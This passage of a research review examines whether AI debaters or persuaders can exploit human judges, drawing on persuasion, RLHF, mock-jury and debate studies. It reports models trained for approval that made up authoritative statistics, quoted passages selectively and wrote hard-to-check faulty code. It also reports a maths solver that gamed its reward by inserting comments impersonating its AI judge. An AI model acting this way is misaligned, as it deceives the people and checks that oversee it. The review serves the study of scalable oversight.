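Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving chatbots information about participants. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons in the chatbot's instructions, trained chatbots on conversations that included personal details, and gave such details to the reward model. The details covered nine characteristics, including age, education, party, political knowledge and how much the person trusted AI. Conversations without this information changed opinions by 8.5 points, and including it added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added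 more than one point.

Personalization can help only if different people respond differently to the same message. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as support for theories that these differences are small. Small differences would help a debater that has few verdicts from its own judge, because a model trained on other people would already capture most of what makes an argument persuasive.

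However, the personal information resembled what a jury consultant might get from a questionnaire, and didn't include a long record of how the same person had reacted to other arguments. Two people of the same age, education and party may still have different weaknesses, and such a profile wouldn't show the difference. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of a profile, and a debater with thousands of verdicts from one judge might gain more.

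#### More claims and less accuracy

The reward model led the open chatbots to make 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, but lowered the share of claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues also found a similar pattern when they instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence. It became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

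They argue that the amount of information is a key reason some chatbots persuade better than others. When they compared strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. At that rate, though, 1.15 extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points the search added. The reward model must have selected unusually persuasive claims or responded to something besides the number of claims.

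The loss of accuracy doesn't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues told one chatbot to make up information. It made more inaccurate claims than a chatbot with the ordinary instructions to use facts, but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't add to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the study with researchers from four universities. Its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that chatbots may run out of reliable facts when they try to make many claims.

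AISI also notes that people may be less willing to have long, detailed political conversations outside an experiment. This limits what the study can predict about elections, but it is less of a concern for a debate judge, who has agreed to listen.

### Training a model to win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure of training a chatbot against a reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people on questions with known answers to find out whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, even when nobody intends this.

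In one of their tasks, Wen and colleagues had a model answer questions about long passages. For each question, the model chose between one right and one wrong answer and argued for its choice. They trained it in two ways. The first used a reward model trained on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected from human judges in their debate research. The second used a general reward model trained on the preferences of people comparing chatbots online.

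The other task was programming, which had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Wen and colleagues watched how people checked programs and saw that each person usually wrote two or three simple tests. In training, they therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule's correlation with human ratings was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's ratings. The limit would be about $\sqrt{0.63}$, or 0.79, by the earlier formula for models trained on other people.

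After the training, 35 evaluators judged answers about the passages and 10 students judged programs. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after training. Wen and colleagues had dismissed some evaluators after a trial stage for being inaccurate or careless, and paid a bonus for correct judgements. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people approved.

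| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts from debate research | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up with an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

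An evaluator can make two kinds of mistake: approving a wrong output or rejecting a correct one. Call the changes in how often these happen, as shares of all outputs, $\Delta W$ and $\Delta R$. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, then

$$\Delta\text{approval} = \Delta W - \Delta R, \qquad \Delta\text{error} = \Delta W + \Delta R$$

For the reward model trained on debate verdicts, $\Delta W$ is about 10.8 points and $\Delta R$ about 4.8. People approved more wrong answers and rejected more right ones, so the training made the arguments a worse guide to the truth. In the programming task, $\Delta W$ is about 14 points and $\Delta R$ is almost zero, so nearly all the additional mistakes were approvals of faulty programs.

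#### How the outputs misled people

Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, or gave irrelevant quotations. After training, it argued more consistently, made up statistics that sounded authoritative, and picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators usually checked for first, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, a program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before training for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet its evaluator found the mistake easily because the code was clear.

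After training, evaluators used the full time for the passages and slightly more time than before for the programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after training than before, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

#### How much depends on the time limit?

Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so evaluators could check only part of each passage. The correct answers came from readers without a time limit, so careful readers could evidently find them.

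Wen and colleagues tested only short time limits, so their finding is limited to hurried judges. A judge with an hour might have rejected many of the same arguments. This limitation matters less for debate, because debate is meant for questions that the judge can't fully check.

#### Training for correctness instead

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. People judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under training for approval. This supports the idea that the reward for approval, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the outputs misleading.

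The comparison is harder to interpret for the passages than for the programs. Training for correctness rewarded the right choice but did nothing to improve the argument for it. The arguments were often unconvincing, and evaluators frequently said they were unsure. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as disapproval, so some of the lower false positive rate may come from poor arguments for both right and wrong answers.

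### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found that, during training on the passage questions, the software cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models received none of the story. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it can only improve its score by making its answers sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

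They then fixed these problems for the general reward model by using a newer language model that could read the full stories, giving the reward model the stories too, and letting the chatbot reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from the full stories.

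Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They say cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, as earlier debate experiments had done. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentioned these choices, and that judges in the earlier experiments had other help in deciding what was true.

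The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary chatbot training misleads people, but it weakens the evidence on transfer less. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and their findings don't change the fact that real evaluators, who could see the full passage, approved more wrong answers after the training. Their corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and they didn't test how convincing its wrong answers were.

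The flawed setup also resembles one side of a debate. However well it knows the story, a debater told to defend the wrong answer can't raise its score by becoming more accurate, only by becoming more convincing. The same was true of the model that saw only the start of each story. For that debater, the original experiment may be a better guide than the corrected one.

The programming result is the most reliable of the three. Chandna and colleagues found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems, and that a limit on output length might have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the effect.

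### When the listener is also a model

Some recent work trains persuaders against simulated listeners and tests them on other simulated listeners. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small language model to persuade a larger one that played people with different reasons for resisting. The listener fully accepted the proposal in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best persuader without this training. With two listeners not used in training, the full acceptance rates were 75% and 45%.

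These rates can't be used to estimate how well the results carry over to people, since some language models may agree more readily than others. Liu and colleagues did not test human listeners, and they describe transfer to people as an open question.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built persuasion games from the records of London's Old Bailey criminal court, with a prosecutor who chooses how to present evidence. Training against listeners with various biases changed beliefs 2.5 to 12% more than training only against listeners who weigh evidence by the rules of probability. People helped check the labels on the evidence, but the reported gains in persuasion came from language models. The study may help developers build more varied judge models, but it gives no estimate of how well the resulting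 arguments would work on a jury.

### Which results show judge error?

Only an experiment with an independent standard of what people should have decided can show judge error.

| Task | Effect on people | Independent standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a square | Target chosen in 70% of rounds, against a baseline of 50% | No |
| Pressing for the common shape | 11.7 errors instead of 9.5 | Yes |
| Political conversations | 2.32 or 0.63 points more opinion change | No |
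| Checking answers and programs | 18 to 24 points more approval of wrong outputs | Yes |

Even a sensible player could have come to prefer the target square in the game with two squares. Each square held 25 rewards, so sticking to either one for the whole game would have earned the same amount. But players saw only the rewards on the square they picked, and the adversary made the target look better, so preferring it was a reasonable response to misleading evidence. A judge who sees only the quotations that favour one answer is in a similar position, and may reach a wrong verdict without reasoning badly.

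The task with the common and rare shapes does show error, because its rules specify when to press. But these errors are lapses of attention and provide little evidence about how people weigh arguments. The investment game is harder to classify, because people lost money by trusting an adversary that later stopped repaying them, but they had no way of knowing that it would.

The political conversations show only that participants were persuaded. Most political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. The drop in accuracy is concerning, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign in their tests that the false claims were what persuaded people.

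Wen and colleagues provide the best evidence of the kind of judge error that matters for debate. Their evaluators approved answers and programs that were known to be wrong, and did so more often after the model had trained against a stand-in for human approval. The version with verdicts from debate research is especially close to a debater that learns from its judge's past decisions, but it is also one of the versions with the cut-off stories, so the size of its effect is uncertain. The evaluators also saw only the model's own argument, with nobody to point out an invented statistic or a missing sentence.

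## Has machine search found weaknesses that human experts missed?

Many jury consultants search for arguments, as AI debaters do, as well as making predictions. They try out a case on focus groups or mock juries and drop the arguments that don't persuade, which is a slow search with live listeners. To have found something new, a machine has to beat people who search this way, not just people who guess.

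### Mock juries as a search

In a mock trial, lawyers present a shortened case to people who resemble the likely jurors and ask for their verdicts and reasons. Jury Analyst's *The Cost of Skipping AI in Trial Prep*, a podcast from a company that sells simulated juries, gives the usual number of participants as 12 to 36. Insurance Journal's *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (2026) reports that some American law firms now hire up to 1,200 online mock jurors, at less than $60 each for about an hour. Different groups hear different versions of the argument, and the lawyers keep testing until they find the strongest. The method comes from *JuryBall*, a 2024 book by three trial lawyers.

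The number of listeners limits what such a search can find. Suppose that about half of the mock jurors vote for the client, and that the true effects of different versions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ percentage points. If $k$ people hear each version, chance alone gives the measured share a standard error of $50/\sqrt{k}$ points. The correlation between measured and true effects is then

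$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 2500/k}}$$

The table puts this into the earlier selection formula, with $\sigma = 5$.

| Search | Correlation ($\rho$) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 versions, 18 mock jurors each | 0.39 | 1.1 points |
| 4 versions, 300 each | 0.87 | 4.5 points |
| 12 versions, 100 each | 0.71 | 5.8 points |
| 40 versions, 30 each | 0.48 | 5.2 points |
| 1,000 drafts scored by a learned model | 0.37 (assumed) | 6.0 points |

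A traditional mock trial involves very little searching. But using 1,200 mock jurors would do about as well as using a mediocre model of the jury to choose among 1,000 drafts. The model has a clearer advantage if the versions differ less. At $\sigma = 1$, using the model would gain 1.2 points if its correlation stayed the same, while using the 1,200 mock jurors would gain only about 0.3.

Evidence that mock juries change real verdicts is harder to interpret. Insurance Journal retells a case from *JuryBall* in which the defence offered $15 million to a victim of child sexual abuse in New Mexico. Tests on mock jurors suggested that even a bad result at trial would bring at least $77 million, and the real jury awarded $485 million. The tests may well have helped the lawyers reject a low offer, but they don't show that the tested argument won more money than an untested one would have, and the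 people telling the story sell the method. In another case in the article, lawyers who had gathered a lot of data on the jury pool won less than 10% of what they asked for. Insurers blame these techniques for rising awards, but outside investment in lawsuits has also grown quickly.

### Testing political advertisements

Political campaigns run a similar search with better measurement. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Each person watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The data include every suitable experiment from one testing company in the 2018 and 2020 elections, so the campaigns couldn't leave out advertisements that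 failed.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The figure of 1.4 is the corrected one from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. On average, the standard deviation of the advertisements' effects was about half the size of the mean effect. The campaigns tested roughly four advertisements per experiment, and the best of four should be about one standard deviation above average. A campaign that always identified the best one would therefore run advertising about 50% more persuasive than average. Hewitt and colleagues estimate from simulations that a campaign with a media budget of between $500,000 and $5 million should spend 10 to 13% of it on such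 tests. They assume that differences between advertisements shrink in proportion when people see them outside a survey.

Theories of persuasion were a poor substitute for testing advertisements. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code advertisements for features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts. In 39 comparisons, only one feature, how "pushy" the advertisement was, had a consistent and statistically significant relationship with persuasion in every type of election where they measured it. Pushiness predicted how favourably people saw the candidate but not how they would vote.

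Professionals also can't reliably tell by intuition which messages will persuade best. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports on a study in which people who work in politics did no better than the public at predicting the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. But in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners forecast the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, although all three groups overestimated the effects.

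These results support the idea that search can find effective messages that experts would overlook. But people wrote all the advertisements, so the experiments could only show which human idea worked best.

The experiments also measured how much the advertisements varied in their effects, a measurement that the earlier comparison between striking jurors and searching for arguments lacked. In that comparison, a search among 1,000 arguments beat six strikes only if the spread among arguments was more than about 0.13 of the spread among people. For these advertisements, the largest spread was only about 0.03 standard deviations. At that level, with equally accurate forecasts, the search would gain less than a quarter as much as the strikes. Arguments about an unfamiliar question probably vary more in their effects than short advertisements for candidates many voters have already made up their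 minds about, but a developer would need to measure that spread rather than assume it is large.

### AI mock jurors

Language models would nearly eliminate the cost of mock jurors if they could stand in for them. Several companies already sell simulated juries, but the independent evidence is discouraging. Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case* describes a 2025 comparison of commercial AI jurors in two cases. The AI jurors' predictions differed widely from human decisions, from each other, and even between runs of the same system.

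Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, collected a larger set of human answers, from about 1,200 people eligible for jury service. Each person read one of four versions of a robbery case in which the defendant's alleged accomplice had confessed. The versions differed in how directly the confession identified the defendant. People rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find the defendant guilty. Harrington and Stillwell then gave three language models from 2025 the same task, along with each person's sex, ethnicity, political party, income and education.

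| | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 points | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 points | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 points | −2.34 |

They compare these errors with 2.03 points, the average distance between a person's rating and the group's mean, and conclude that all three models did worse than people. This benchmark is too strict for a simulated individual, because two people from the same group would differ by about $\sqrt{2} \times 2.03$, or 2.9 points, if ratings followed a normal distribution. GPT-4.1 therefore predicted a person's rating at least as well as another person's rating would have.

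A lawyer searching for the best argument also needs to know whether the simulated jurors prefer the same arguments as real people, which the averages don't show. Claude's low ratings would do no harm in that search if they were low by the same amount for every version.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Wu had 20 language models, most of them newer than these three, play jurors with different political views in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. On a 0-to-15 severity scale, adding the statement made the average verdict more lenient for five models, by up to 0.55 points, and harsher for the other 15, by up to 0.59 points. A lawyer who asked two models whether a client should speak could therefore easily get opposite advice. Wu compares the results with earlier research on human juries but had no human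 verdicts on the same cases, so the study can't show which model is most realistic.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* (2025) repeated an earlier mock-jury experiment with language models and likewise found that they may interpret some features of a case differently from people. Training on human verdicts might help. Harrington and Stillwell fine-tuned a small open model on their 1,200 responses and brought its ratings much closer to those of people. But they had no separate set of responses for testing, so the model may have learned only the average answers to four scenarios. It would need to predict reactions to a new scenario before anyone could use it to search for arguments.

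### Intuition against models in a simple game

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the Choice Engineering Competition, the closest thing to a direct contest between expert intuition and search against a model. Researchers had to steer people towards a target option in the same game that Dezfouli and colleagues used, which has 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side.

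The competition had two tracks. In the static track, designers fixed all the rewards before the game began. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could place each reward in response to the player's earlier choices. Designers in either track could rely on psychological intuition or optimize their rewards against a quantitative model of how people choose. Even the static track allows

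$$\binom{100}{25}^2 \approx 6 \times 10^{46}$$

different schedules, far too many to try on people.

Dan and Loewenstein first ran simulations with players that followed Q-learning, the simple learning rule described earlier. These players chose the target 64% of the time under a static schedule optimized for Q-learning and 70% under a dynamic one. A common-sense schedule, with the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end, got 55%. Schedules optimized for CATIE, a model of choice these players did not follow, did worse than common sense, with 53% for the static version and 52% for the dynamic one. The competition therefore tested whether anyone had a good enough model of people.

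#### Two winners

The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people, assigning more of them to the schedules that were doing best. Two papers seem to disagree about which entry did best. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that the model-based approach was the most successful, and Technion UK (2025) identifies CATIE as the model behind the best schedule. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that its authors' intuitive program beat every other entry, with players choosing the target 69.8% of the time.

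The papers are about different tracks. The schedule based on CATIE won the static track, while the intuitive program, called RaCaS, was a dynamic entry. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also compared both versions of RaCaS with the static winner, and the confidence intervals for the differences imply that the static winner got about 65%. The claim that model-based design was the most successful therefore holds for fixed schedules but not for the competition as a whole.

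RaCaS is based on the idea that people like to discover patterns. It first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, then made rewards more frequent again. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. The program mostly placed the other option's rewards at moments when the player was expected to choose the target, or saved them for the end. Players earned 25.4 cents on average, about what they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents.

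#### Adapting and modelling

Putting these results together with the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much modelling and adapting each contribute.

| | Designed by intuition | Optimized against a model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | About 64% | About 65% |
| Adapts to the player | 69.8% | 70% |

The 64% figure comes from *Behind RaCaS*, an account by the program's designers, whose own static entry did not differ significantly from the static winner. Dezfouli and colleagues got the 70% figure in tests with people.

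Adapting to the player added about five points, whoever designed the rewards. Using a model added one point at most. The comparison in the bottom row is less certain than the one in the top row, because the two experiments recruited different people. The average for RaCaS has a standard error of about one point, and the average for Dezfouli and colleagues is probably less precise, so a real difference of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. Even so, search and expert insight seem to have performed about equally well.

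The experts also had some help from experiment. *Behind RaCaS* explains that the idea came from watching colleagues play early versions in the lab and hearing them repeatedly say they had worked out the logic. The designers then refined the program in further trials. This small search on real people suggested an attraction to patterns, which the standard models of learning from rewards don't contain, so no amount of search against those models could have found it. A more flexible neural network might have learned it, but only if the players in its training data had met such patterns.

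Patterns may not be what attracted people. RaCaS also hid the other option's rewards, which made that option look worse, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate an attraction to patterns from other explanations, such as a feeling of control or a dislike of risk.

How much a debater gains from adapting depends on how much the judge reveals. The game's player revealed a preference 100 times. A judge who reads a complete argument in silence gives the debater nothing to adapt to, so the debater can rely only on a model of the judge. If the judge asks questions or reports changes in confidence, a debater could gain from adapting even with a poor model, and so could a skilled human advocate.

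### Would anyone recognise the tactics?

Most of the tactics that search has found so far look familiar once described, because con artists, debaters and careless programmers already used them. Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary that placed rewards on the option it didn't want players to choose when they were unlikely to choose it. In the investment game, it built trust before taking the money. The reward model used by Hackenburg and colleagues favoured replies with more factual claims. The models that Wen and colleagues studied were trained for approval, and learned to quote selectively and to write programs whose faults were hard to find.

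However, recognising a trick afterwards doesn't prove that an expert would have invented it or known when to use it. Search has found something that experts *missed* if experts with the same opportunities to learn about the judge can't produce anything equally effective. It has found something that *no human could have found* if, in addition, experts who study successful examples can neither explain why they work nor produce new ones.

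None of these three studies gave experts the same opportunities as the machine, so none passes even the first test. The RaCaS result suggests that experts with those opportunities would have done about as well as the machine in the simplest game.

Images are the best candidate for the second test. An algorithm can calculate, for each of thousands of pixels, whether lightening or darkening it slightly will push a neural network towards a different label. The study of subtle image manipulations mentioned earlier found that such changes also influence people, though far less than they influence machines. An artist could paint a dog that looks more like a cat, but nobody would choose thousands of tiny brightness changes by hand or learn much from looking at them.

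Something similar might be possible in an argument. Readers can see every word, unlike a change to a single pixel, but many small effects might still add up without anyone noticing their cause. Suppose an argument involves 200 choices between two wordings, and one wording in each pair moves the judge 0.1 points further on a scale from 0 to 100. Always choosing the better wording would gain 10 points over choosing at random. If verdicts vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, a consultant would need to test each version on more than 600,000 people to detect one of these effects reliably.

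A learned model doesn't need to be sure about any of them. If it were trained on 20,000 verdicts in which all 200 choices varied at random, it would pick the better wording about 64% of the time. The standard error of each estimated effect would be $2 \times 20/\sqrt{20{,}000}$, or 0.28 points, so an effect of 0.1 points would have the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.1/0.28) \approx 0.64$. The expected gain over random choice would be

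$$200 \times 0.05 \times (2 \times 0.64 - 1) \approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

An expert who read the resulting argument would see nothing unusual. This example assumes that the effects are independent and that they carry over from one argument to another, which may be false. Hewitt and colleagues found that even broad advertising features that worked in one election often failed in the next, which counts against the second assumption.

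### A fair test on arguments

A fair test would compare experienced advocates, perhaps trial lawyers or champion debaters, with a language model searching against a learned judge model. Both should defend the same wrong answers to questions whose correct answers are known. They should also have the same source material and word limit, and enough time to use the material.

It is most important that the experts and the machine have access to the same number of human verdicts. If the machine's judge model learns from 5,000 verdicts, the experts should be able to read those verdicts and the arguments behind them. If the experts can try drafts on 1,200 mock judges, the machine should get 1,200 more verdicts too. The machine can use more computation, because the test is meant to measure the advantage of scoring thousands of drafts automatically. A third group of arguments should come from the same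 language model without any search. Otherwise, the machine might win only because the language model writes well.

Judges who took no part in the training or the trials should then decide which answers to accept. Reusing the same judges would favour whichever side happened to fit their chance reactions. Each group of arguments would again need about 1,500 verdicts to reveal a five-point difference. The judges should also see arguments for correct answers, so that a judge who accepts everything doesn't look like one with a particular weakness.

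If the search beat the experts, they could study its most successful arguments and try again with new questions and new judges. If they then caught up, that would show the machine had found a trick people can learn. If they still lagged behind, and the machine still did better than the same model without search, that would be the first good evidence of a weakness in human judgement that only a machine could exploit.

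## What happens when an opponent can reply?

Two searching debaters can cancel each other out, much as two equally good jury consultants do. Suppose each delivers the best of $n$ drafts, chosen with equally accurate judge models. Let $\delta$ be the lead the right answer would have without any search, and let $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_F$ be the spread of effects among drafts for the true and the false answer. By the selection formula, the right answer's average lead becomes

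$$\delta + \rho\, m_n (\sigma_T - \sigma_F)$$

If the spreads are equal, both sides gain equally from searching and the lead stays at $\delta$. Harder search by both sides helps the judge if drafts for the true answer vary more, perhaps because a few of them include the decisive passage, and hurts the judge if drafts for the false answer vary more.

The formula leaves out the opponent's ability to tell the judge what is wrong with an argument. This ability makes a debate different from an exchange of strikes, which only remove jurors.

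### Which flaws survive a reply?

In the footbridge example, an opponent can correct the selective quotation because they know the missing sentence about new cracks, can read it out in a few seconds, and can prove that it is in the inspector's report. A flaw may survive when any of these three conditions fails.

Sometimes the opponent can't find the flaw. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, warn that stronger models might confuse the judge with what Beth Barnes in 2020 called obfuscated arguments. If an argument has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36%. An opponent can correctly say that the argument probably contains a mistake, but can't show the judge where it is.

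Other flaws take too long to explain. A debater can use ten words to accuse its opponent of misquoting a source, while the opponent may need a hundred to show that the quotation was fair. Under a strict word limit, the false accusation can succeed. A judge may also reject a correction because it conflicts with something they already believe.

Quirks of style are a different case because both sides can use them. If a judge favours confident language and both debaters sound confident, neither gains an advantage, even though neither has pointed out the quirk.

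A simple model shows how much of a search's gain a reply might remove. Suppose a draft's effect on the judge is the sum of a durable part and a refutable part, which vary independently, and a good reply removes only the refutable part. If the standard deviation is 10 points for the whole effect and 5 points for the durable part, the durable part accounts for a quarter of the variance. A debater that perfectly predicts the judge's reaction to each draft on its own would gain about 32 points ($10 \times 3.24$) by choosing the best of 1,000. After the reply, only a quarter of that gain, or about 8 points, would remain. If the debater instead scored each draft together with the opponent's best reply, it would search directly for durable effects and keep about 16 points ($5 \times 3.24$). An opponent therefore reduces what search can gain, but also gives the debater a reason to look for flaws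 that survive a reply.

### Search with and without an opponent

Khan and colleagues compared debaters, who face an opponent, with consultants, who argue alone. Both kinds of speaker could read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments. Software marked any quotation that matched the story exactly. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote up to 150 words and a consultant wrote up to 300, so the judge read about the same amount either way. The table gives the judges' accuracy when the speakers chose the best of 16 drafts.

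| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

With the full story in front of it, the model judge got 92.5% right.

Khan and colleagues then varied how much the speakers searched. Debaters that won more often made the model judge more accurate, and the advantage of defending the right answer grew with their skill. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because search helped them more when defending the wrong answer. In both setups, the model that chose among the drafts couldn't see the story, so it had no direct way to favour true arguments. Khan and colleagues suggest that chatbots already argue well for correct answers, which leaves more room to improve the case for wrong ones. An opponent presumably removes much of that improvement.

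Part of the contrast is arithmetic, however. A consultant defends the right answer half of the time. Let $a_T$ be how often the judge agrees when the consultant is right, and $a_F$ how often when it is wrong. Then

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{a_T + a_F}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + a_T - a_F}{2}$$

Since $a_T$ can't exceed 1, the judge's accuracy can be at most $1.5 - w$ when a consultant's win rate $w$ is above one half. Arnesen and colleagues note that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Its accuracy with them was therefore below 60%, even if it rejected only wrong answers. Debates between two copies of the same model have no such limit, because one copy wins and the other loses however skilled they are.

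This suggests that the trend depends on how easily the judge agrees. By the formula for accuracy, the model judge accepted right answers from consultants only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while for people the difference was 56 points. The result still matters, because a judge that agrees with everyone is useless as a supervisor.

Khan and colleagues measured the effect of more search only with model judges. They tested human judges only with the 16-draft version, so the study can't show whether more search would make them better or worse. The search was also small. The best debaters stopped improving at about 16 drafts, but the 32-draft version used a setting that made the drafts more varied, which may have hidden a further gain.

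### Training to win

Arnesen and colleagues went beyond best-of-n by training a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, to win debates about the same kind of story. They first built a learned judge model by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Their debater then practised against itself, and training made it more likely to give speeches that raised the judge model's confidence in its side. They trained a consultant the same way, but without an opponent.

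On 433 new questions, the judge model was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version from before this practice. Training raised the consultant's win rate from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate, because the consultant had become more convincing whether or not it was right. The limit from the previous section can't explain the lack of improvement, since at a win rate of 50% the judge could in principle have been right every time.

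After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first.

Arnesen and colleagues then tested the same versions with GPT-4o, a judge that wasn't used in training. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across versions of the debater, but only 0.51 across versions of the consultant. The consultant seems to have learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge it was trained against, as would be expected if it were exploiting model error. An opponent may therefore discourage overoptimization as well as expose particular falsehoods. Both judges were OpenAI models, though, so the debater's high correlation doesn't show that its arguments would work equally well on people.

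### How much do rebuttals contribute?

The natural explanation for these results is that debaters refute each other's bad arguments. Arnesen and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the judge two consultants, one arguing for each answer, who never saw each other's speeches.

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
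| Two consultants, read side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points, and 7 of those points remained when neither side could answer the other. Rebuttal can explain at most the other 2 points, and the debaters' different training may account for some of those. One-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as two-turn debates.

Other experiments had similar results. Khan and colleagues got the best results from model judges after one or two rounds, and a weaker judge became clearly less accurate in longer debates. In Elasky and colleagues' format, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and a critic said whether it agreed. Removing the later speeches, in which the two models answered each other, made no measurable difference.

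The critic in that experiment had read the solution before commenting, so its first statement was already a reply. In three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested, having a critic reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Debate didn't help in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's comments instead of checking them. A reply helps only if the opponent knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks it.

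These results leave open whether better debaters would benefit more from rebuttal. When Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong, the most common problem was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had picked poor quotations. A debater that can't find the best evidence for its own side probably isn't good at spotting what the other side left out. A small model like Arnesen and colleagues' may be especially limited at this.

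### When the critic exploits the judge

An opponent may matter more during training, when a debater has thousands of chances to discover what the judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, which stayed fixed throughout training, judged whether each answer was correct. Its judgments directly determined the reward, so the solver was rewarded for a wrong answer only when the judge made a mistake.

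Without an opponent, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. The solver learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's own written analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

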